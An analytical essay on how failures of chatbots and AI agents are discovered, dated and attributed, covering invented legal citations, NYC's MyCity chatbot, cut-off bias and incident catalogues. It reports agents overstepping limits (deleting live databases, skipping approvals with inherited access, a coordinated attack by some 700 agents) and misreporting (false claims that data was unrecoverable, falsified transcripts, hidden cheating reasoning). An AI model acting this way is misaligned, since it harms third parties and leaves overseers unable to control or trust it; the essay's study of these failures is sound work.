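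Automated checking could eventually supply the missing denominator. Liu and colleagues' own checking agent, running on the August 2025 model GPT-5, found most of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were right. Claude Code, running on the 2026 model Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its warnings were right.

Even Claude Code would raise many false alarms if someone ran it on every filing. About a quarter of the citations in the test material were false, far more than one would expect in real briefs. For every 100 planted errors, it raised about 63 correct warnings and 20 wrong ones. If there were ten times as many sound citations for each false one, and it misjudged them at the same rate, it would raise about 200 wrong warnings for the same 63 correct ones. Someone would have to check each warning before accusing a lawyer.

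Gaps in free databases cause some of these false alarms. The test included 132 real citations that CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, could not match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked elsewhere.

The software has already found errors that human readers overlooked for years. Liu and colleagues took their test material from briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, which they assumed were free of errors. Their agent found more than ten real mistakes, such as volume 216 for volume 276. These were clerical errors rather than invented cases, and they may have misled nobody. They still show that, long before chatbots, a wrong citation could remain in a court file for four years or more without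 anyone recording it.

Charlotin's own checking tool, PelAIkan, found a case closer to a missed fabrication. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, decided in January 2026, the court warned a man representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained invented material. PelAIkan identified at least two inventions and several misrepresentations in it. The case is on the list because the judge had raised the subject of AI, and otherwise the problems in the brief would probably have gone unrecorded.

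### New York's business chatbot

An opponent and a judge read court filings, but usually only the business owner who asked the question read an answer from New York City's MyCity chatbot. The city launched the chatbot as a pilot in October 2023, using Microsoft software, to help people find out which rules applied to them. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot had told its reporters in tests that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

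The tests showed that the answers were wrong, but not that anyone had followed them. The people most likely to lose money were tenants and workers who had never seen the conversations. A landlord who turned a tenant away, believing this was legal, would have no reason to mention a chatbot, and the tenant would have no reason to suspect one. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, could complain to Air Canada because he had both read the false answer and lost money by relying on it.

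MyCity also shows how a delay can depend on the choice of starting point. The public learned of the errors about five months after the launch. But The Markup's reporters spotted the errors as soon as they received the answers, because they were testing the chatbot and knew what to look for. If a landlord received the same answer in the first week and acted on it, that failure may still be undiscovered. A researcher could defend recording the delay for MyCity as five months, zero or unknown, and each choice would change the average delay.

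The city kept the chatbot online after the report and defended it as a pilot that would improve. Early in 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, moved to shut it down to save money. Old conversations, if the city kept them, could show how many people asked about vouchers or tips and what the chatbot told them. Finding out what those people did next would require interviews or a search through complaints to the city's housing and labour agencies. Without that work, we can't tell whether there were no victims or several hundred.

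### How a short record hides slow failures

Suppose that, for both chatbots and agents, half of all failures surface one month after they happen and the other half after 18 months. The true average delay is then 9.5 months. But if people have been watching agents for only 12 months, none of the slower failures could have surfaced yet, and the known agent delays average one month. Judging delays from the failures found so far is an error called cut-off bias.

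A longer record reduces the error but does not remove it. If people have watched chatbots for 36 months, the same number of failures may happen every month, with half discovered after one month and half after 18. The fast failures from the first 35 months have then surfaced, but the slow ones only from the first 18, so the known delays average about 6.8 months. Someone who compared this with an agent record in which only the fast failures have surfaced would conclude that chatbot failures take nearly seven times as long to discover, although the example assumes no difference.

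The real record of chatbot failures is also older than the record of agent failures. ChatGPT has been public for about four years, while agents built on language models have been in wide use for about two. Torres Campos took more than ten months to surface, so any record that closed six months after the hearing would miss it. Some agent failures from the summer of 2026 may take just as long to surface, so nobody could know about them yet.

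Engineers who test how long light bulbs last face a milder version of this problem. Some bulbs are still burning when the test ends, but the engineers know how many and can allow for them, whereas nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered. A researcher can compare chatbots and agents more fairly by giving both the same window, for example by leaving out failures less than a year old and counting only discoveries made within a year of the failure. In the invented example, both would then average one month to discovery, which correctly shows no difference between them, but the slow half of the failures would still be uncounted for both.

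### When companies search their own logs

Since mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their records for old incidents, which also creates a bias in the opposite direction. These searches uncover failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and those failures are already old when they are found.

In the same invented example, twenty agent failures happen in one month. Ten surface a month later, and the other ten would surface after 18 months. At month 12 the company searches its logs and finds the remaining ten, six months sooner than they would have surfaced. The average delay among known failures still rises from one month to 6.5. If nobody has searched for chatbot failures of the same age, their known average is still one month, so agent failures appear to go undiscovered far longer than chatbot failures. A company that searches thoroughly can therefore end up with a worse-looking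 record than one that never searches.

The searches of 2026 were mainly for agents that had entered places they should not have. A company looking for intrusions has no particular reason to examine an invented precedent or a false answer about tips. Companies that keep chat logs could search for those errors too, but a wrong legal answer is much harder to recognise automatically than a break-in, and reading customers' conversations raises privacy concerns.

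The two biases would cancel out only by luck, and they do not affect all agents equally. For agents that a developer tests itself, log searches will add some late-discovered failures to the public record. No company can search the logs of agents that customers run on their own machines, so for those agents cut-off bias is probably the larger of the two, and the failures known so far will mostly be those that somebody noticed quickly.

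## What the cases share, and what agents change

The table gives the four dates for each of the ten cases whose records are good enough to compare. The first five rows are chatbot cases and the last five are agent cases. *Torres Campos* counts as a chatbot case here, although nobody established that a chatbot invented the precedent.

| Case | Failure | First notice | Identification | Responsibility settled | Who noticed | Attribution question in doubt | Human checkpoint |
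|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torres Campos* | Before 19 Sep 2024 | Aug 2025 or later; exact date unknown | Never | 5 Mar 2026 | Opposing side | Which system, if any; effect on the ruling | Yes: two lawyers and a commissioner |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | 1 Mar 2023 | 15 Mar 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 22 Jun 2023 | Opposing lawyers | Which system, until the lawyers admitted it | Yes: the lawyer who signed |
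| Air Canada | 11 Nov 2022 | Unknown; by 5 Feb 2023 | By 5 Feb 2023 | 14 Feb 2024 | Customer | Who must answer | Only the customer |
| *Garcia* | From Apr 2023; exact date unknown | Unknown; by 22 Oct 2024 | Unknown; by 22 Oct 2024 | Settlement by Jan 2026 | Mother | Whether it caused the death | Only the user |
| *Raine* | From Dec 2024, as alleged | About 18 Apr 2025 | Same day | Open | Parents | Whether it caused the death | Only the user |
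| Replit | 17 or 18 Jul 2025 | Within about a day | Same day | By 23 Jul 2025 | User | None | None; the agent ignored an instruction to ask first |
| MJ Rathbun | About 11 Feb 2026 | Same day | Agent at once; model unknown | Open; operator anonymous | Target | Which model; who must answer | None |
| PocketOS | 24 Apr 2026 | By 25 Apr 2026 | By 25 Apr 2026 | Unknown | User | Who must answer | None |
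| Medicare | 19 Jun 2026 | By 12 Aug 2026 | Same day | Admission on 10 Sep 2026; legal liability open | OpenAI | Who must answer in law | None |
| Hugging Face | 11 Jul 2026 | By 13 Jul 2026 | 20 Jul 2026 | 21 Jul 2026 | Victim | Which system, for nine days | None |

The best-documented cases don't show that agent failures stay hidden longer than chatbot failures, despite the warnings about agents. Someone noticed four of the five agent failures within about two days, while the quickest chatbot discovery, in *Mata*, took two weeks. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because all ten cases became well known, and deletions and public attacks are easy to notice. The agent delays might also be longer if Anthropic and Google had published the dates on which they noticed their models' intrusions.

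### Two delays of about the same length

Air Canada's 89 days and the 84 days usually quoted for the Medicare intrusion measure different things, though the numbers are close. The 89 days end when the airline admitted to Jake Moffatt that its chatbot's answer was misleading, which he already knew and had complained about. The 84 days (83 in a single time zone) end when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which had not known that anything had happened.

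Over matching intervals, OpenAI learned of its failure sooner than Air Canada did but took longer to disclose it. Air Canada had Moffatt's screenshot on day 86 after the failure, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, though it may have had hints of the error since November. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by day 54. Air Canada then took three days to admit the error, while OpenAI took 29 days to tell its victim. The disclosure comparison somewhat favors Air Canada, since it only had to reply to a customer who was already writing to it.

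The delay before the victim knew is harder to compare. Air Canada's employees told Moffatt that late applications were not allowed, but the date is unrecorded. Services Australia's staff opened OpenAI's email on day 84. Someone could make agents look worse by choosing the interval from knowledge to notification, or better by choosing the interval before it.

### Where failures last

The failures that lasted longest occurred where nobody had a reason to check. Torres's lawyer did not look up a precedent that sounded ordinary, nobody but Adam Raine read his conversations, and the Medicare portal kept working after the agent had left. In the short-lived failures, someone had a strong motive to check. Avianca could win by discrediting the citations, Jason Lemkin needed his database, and the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh showed him the article.

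Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe the same pattern in less famous cases. Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds websites from descriptions, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. In both cases the faulty output looked like finished work, though a person used it in the first and an agent put it into running software in the second.

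People can also notice that something is wrong without seeing the failure. Sewell Setzer's mother had tried to limit his use of Character.AI before he died, according to an incident record that Wang, Zhu and colleagues summarise. She could see how much he used the app, but not necessarily what it was writing to him.

Disputes over responsibility also tend to outlast disputes over facts. Air Canada conceded the error and then contested the refund for another year. PocketOS knew within a day which companies' products had destroyed its data, but that did not settle how much each should pay. OpenAI confirmed the main facts of the Medicare intrusion in September, while Australia was still working out which laws applied.

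The invented precedents are the exception. A court fined Leslie Munoz's lawyer without learning where the false details came from, because the lawyer already had a duty to verify them. Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was also obvious once the agents proved to be OpenAI's. How long a dispute over responsibility lasts seems to depend mostly on whether a rule or an admission already points to one party. Such a rule or admission could be present or missing in cases involving either chatbots or agents.

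### Two larger collections

Ten cases can suggest a pattern but can't test it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing it, because they use low-autonomy incidents as a baseline for high-autonomy ones. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories and kept 695 in which a failure arose between a system and the people using or encountering it. In 453 of these, the user was involved in every contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead, and the user only delegated the task, approved what it proposed or observed what it had done.

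The team sorted the failures into 12 kinds, such as unclear sources, insufficient control and undetected errors. All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy. This supports the view that agents bring familiar problems, but less strongly than it first appears, because nearly two thirds of the cases used to derive the categories were low-autonomy, and broad categories tend to cover cases at both levels. The paper calls the result "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents".

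The low-autonomy group also includes systems other than chatbots, such as an Amazon Alexa that played music at full volume at two in the morning until police unplugged it. The high-autonomy group includes a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The study did not cover failures that unfold entirely among agents, so it could not examine how OpenAI's agents organised themselves on their message board.

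Errors that nobody noticed before they affected something else account for 114 of the low-autonomy incidents (25%) and 38 of the high-autonomy ones (16%). Failures that people could see but had no chance to stop account for 6 low-autonomy incidents (1%) and 54 high-autonomy ones (22%). The team draws no conclusions from such differences, because the repositories reflect what people reported. That caution matters most for errors that went unnoticed at first, since they enter a repository only if somebody later detects them. The gap in failures that people had no chance to stop is so large that reporting alone probably doesn't explain it. An obvious explanation is that an agent can finish a damaging action before its user has read about it.

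*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily autonomy can look more dangerous than the evidence supports. It has 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records involving assistants, the least autonomous group, and in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems.

Most of that difference comes from how the events became public. Security researchers produced 76 of the 83 assistant records by reporting a weakness or demonstrating an attack, which seldom harms anyone. They produced only 26 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems. When no attacker was involved, all four assistant failures caused real harm, as did 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones. The gap disappears in these cases, though four records are far too few to establish that it reverses. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted their full catalogue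 of 487 records to give each group the same mix of sources, the rates of real harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Their employer sells security products for agents and would have had a commercial reason to publish the more alarming unadjusted comparison, which makes their caution more credible.

Neither collection measures how long discovery took. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also point out that the two repositories they used do not record whether a checkpoint existed or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. A researcher extending the table above to several hundred cases would have to find the data for most of its columns in the original sources.

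### The missing checkpoint

The best-supported of the four proposed differences between agents and chatbots is that agents often act with no human checkpoint. PocketOS lost its database in about nine seconds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200.

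Yet people with legal training failed to stop the invented precedents at the checkpoints. Two lawyers and a commissioner let the Twigg citation through, and the judge in *H. C. v. Contreras* copied a false one after a lawyer had warned her about it. Some systems that only produce text have no checkpoint. Apple's software once notified users that a darts player had won the championship when the final had not yet been played, and nobody could have stopped the notification before it went out.

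An agent can also inherit permission to skip an approval step. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025 it assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro acquired an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the second approval. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

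A working checkpoint appears to help. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current agents in them. With a defence that required the user's confirmation, none of the five models caused harm. That result presumably depends on the user reading the request.

The missing checkpoint explains why agents can do damage before anyone can intervene, but it explains late discovery much less well. PocketOS had no chance to stop the deletion but noticed it almost at once, while several people read the false precedent in *Torres Campos* and it still lasted more than ten months.

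### Harm to people who never used the system

An agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking software removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo the change, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the case to argue that agents shift harm onto people with no connection to the agent or its user. Services Australia was in a similar position because it had not asked OpenAI for anything.

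Chatbot errors have also affected people outside the conversation. If the false precedent cited by the opposing lawyer influenced the commissioner, Torres lost time with a dog because of it. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the output, but it was back after three days. If a New York landlord had believed the city's chatbot, a tenant could have lost a home without knowing that the chatbot existed.

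Chatbot and agent harms still reach victims differently. A person usually passes a chatbot's text to the victim, who can question that person, as the court questioned Munoz's lawyer. The gym member may have seen only a missing name, with no human decision to ask about, which makes the source harder to trace. The Copilot case makes this distinction less clear, because a chatbot can also repeat a falsehood to anyone who asks, and the victim may never find out who has read it.

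### Many steps, many messages

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and stopping any one of them might have changed nothing. Even a single agent's failure can be hard to trace. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an ordinary program may raise an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can make a bad decision whose effects appear only many steps later. Even leading AI models did poorly on Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether they can find the step at which a run went wrong.

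Longer logs take more work to investigate. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested a method that keeps searching a log for new evidence and ruling out explanations. It consistently helped on the two benchmarks with the longest logs, but on those with shorter logs, the first attempt had already covered most of the evidence.

The Raine case involved a chatbot rather than an agent, but it has the same structure, since the family says the harm built up over months of messages. If anything, it is harder to judge, because much of what mattered happened outside the transcript.

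With an agent, researchers can sometimes rerun the events, which nobody can do with a person's life. Wang, Alam and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that some hazard made a harm more likely. For each report they build two copies of the agent's working environment, identical except that only one contains the hazard. They run the same model many times in both and compare how often the harm occurs. In their notation, the effect is

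τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard, ¬H is its absence, and "do" marks that the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of merely observing it. If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model.

In the researchers' version of the Replit incident, the hazard was a set of software tests that used the live database, and the comparison copy used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 runs without it. Across all the replications, agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it. In 118 of 208 harmful runs, the researchers could remove the harm with one edit at the first harmful step, so the cause could be localized in at least those runs.

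The method shows that a hazard can produce a kind of harm, not that it did so in the original incident, and it uses current models instead of the original. Its replication of the Medicare incident also appears to have tested the wrong hazard. The five models entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs by using a sign-in saved in the browser, but OpenAI told Services Australia, in an email quoted by Information Age, that its model got in "without a private account or password". A high reproduction rate helps little if the original report left out how the agent got in.

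Engineers can recreate an agent's server and permissions much more faithfully than the circumstances of a teenager who used a chatbot. With agents, it is harder to work out how much each of many steps contributed to a failure, but it may be easier to test whether a particular condition mattered at all.

### False reports and surviving logs

Replit's agent told its user that nobody could recover his data, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. Wang, Alam and colleagues consider agents' accounts too unreliable to use in deciding whether harm occurred, so they have a separate program inspect the files and databases after each run.

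Ordinary chatbots also give false reassurance, as ChatGPT did in *Mata* when it vouched for an invented case. Agents can also alter the record, which an ordinary chatbot cannot do. This is a more substantial change, but nobody has yet shown that an agent concealed a failure for long that way.

Written reasoning has a similar weakness. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat a test and found that this can lead models to hide the behaviour. A developer who trains an agent not to produce such reasoning could therefore make its failures harder to find.

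However, agents generate records that few chatbot users keep. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion entirely from logs, whereas Moffatt's claim depended on a screenshot. These records give agents an advantage over chatbots if someone stores the logs and eventually reads them.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or delegation to other agents. They warn that the six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion well within that period. The false precedent in *Torres Campos* surfaced after more than ten months, so a chatbot provider that kept logs only for the minimum period would no longer have had the conversation.

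The developer or operator also tends to hold the logs, and may have the most to lose by searching them. Services Australia could not read the Medicare agent's reasoning, and Shambaugh could not read the messages between MJ Rathbun and its operator.

### Three readings

One reading is that agents continue an old problem. Organisations have long installed software that few people understand, left it running and argued about the consequences. Sookman called the Air Canada ruling "an incremental development" of the law on pre-programmed tools. He was writing about a chatbot in 2024, so applying his view to agents is an inference, but the deletions fit it well because a careless employee could have caused either one. *Torres Campos* also supports this reading, since it has the longest dated discovery delay in the table and may not have involved AI at all. The Hugging Face attack fits badly, because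 no employee chose the target and it is hard to name older office software that would have organised hundreds of copies of itself to pursue one.

Drawing on input from 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues identify three differences between agents and other AI systems: an agent's failures unfold over many steps, it can affect its surroundings directly, and it may combine several models. They conclude that none of these is "strictly unique" to agents, but that each is "considerably more pronounced" in them. This would explain why each proposed difference has a chatbot counterexample and why the agent version is often more extreme. In the PocketOS and gym waiting list cases, for example, the agents acted quickly and then could not undo what they had done.

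Almost any evidence fits this reading until someone specifies how much worse agents are, and in what respect. The paper collects expert judgements about reporting security incidents and does not measure delays. The nearest thing to a measurement is the gap in failures that were too fast to stop, 54 incidents against 6, but it concerns prevention.

Chan and colleagues come closest to saying that agents create a new kind of harm. They distinguish agency from "mistakes or bugs" and write of the "unique and important harms that can result", although they concede that older automated systems cause similar diffuse and long-term harm. The argument is strongest when no person chose the harmful act. A person took the last step in both chatbot cases, since a lawyer filed the invented precedent and Moffatt bought the tickets. But nobody chose to attack Hugging Face. Unlike an ordinary bug, the agents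 selected the target, divided the work and continued after many of them had acknowledged that it was outside their task. The Rathbun case would be a second example if the operator's account is true, but nobody has been able to confirm it.

It is reasonable to call that conduct new, but the Hugging Face case is poor evidence that it delays the discovery of harm or makes harm harder to attribute. The victim noticed within about two days and the two companies identified the agents a week later, which was faster than in most of the chatbot cases.

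Wang, Zhu and colleagues combine parts of the last two positions. They find that greater autonomy changed the form of a failure more often than its category, but they also argue that working with an agent involves more than working with a more capable AI system, because the user is present only now and then. The cases support them on prevention and repair, but the evidence on discovery isn't good enough to choose between the three readings.

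### Other reasons the cases differ

Severity complicates the comparison. A death leads relatives to search a phone, and a lost database stops a business, while a wrong date in a brief may bother nobody. But the agent cases are not consistently more serious. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare incident "low". Cyprus Mail ran its report of the intrusion alongside a list of large Australian data breaches, including one at Origin Energy in July 2026 that exposed the bank and card details of around 900,000 current and former customers. The Medicare case became international news because an AI agent was responsible, so the attention a case gets is a poor measure of the harm it caused.

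The two intrusions in the table also happened during a company's internal tests, so they may be unrepresentative. Of the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In these, an agent missed an ordinary hazard while carrying out its task, such as a test that used a live database. Failures in public use may therefore look more like Replit's, which was discovered quickly, than like a coordinated attack.

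The people who investigated the cases had very different powers. A court could order Munoz's lawyer to explain herself, OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, and Shambaugh had only public records and an anonymous blog post. The catalogues depend just as much on who was looking. A single security research website supplied 75 of the 336 main records that Kumar and colleagues analysed, and excluding those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

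News reports can also get the cause wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against more detailed sources. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Such mistakes attribute human failures to agents, and the opposite can happen when an employee passes off an agent's work as their own.

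Scrutiny has also been uneven. Many of the low-autonomy incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied date from years when few people were looking for AI failures, while most of the high-autonomy ones came later. By October 2026, according to Information Age, OpenAI was using around 7,000 specialised processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for cases of its models doing something nobody intended. By then it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. No company is known to have searched old chatbot conversations for bad legal or financial advice on a similar scale.
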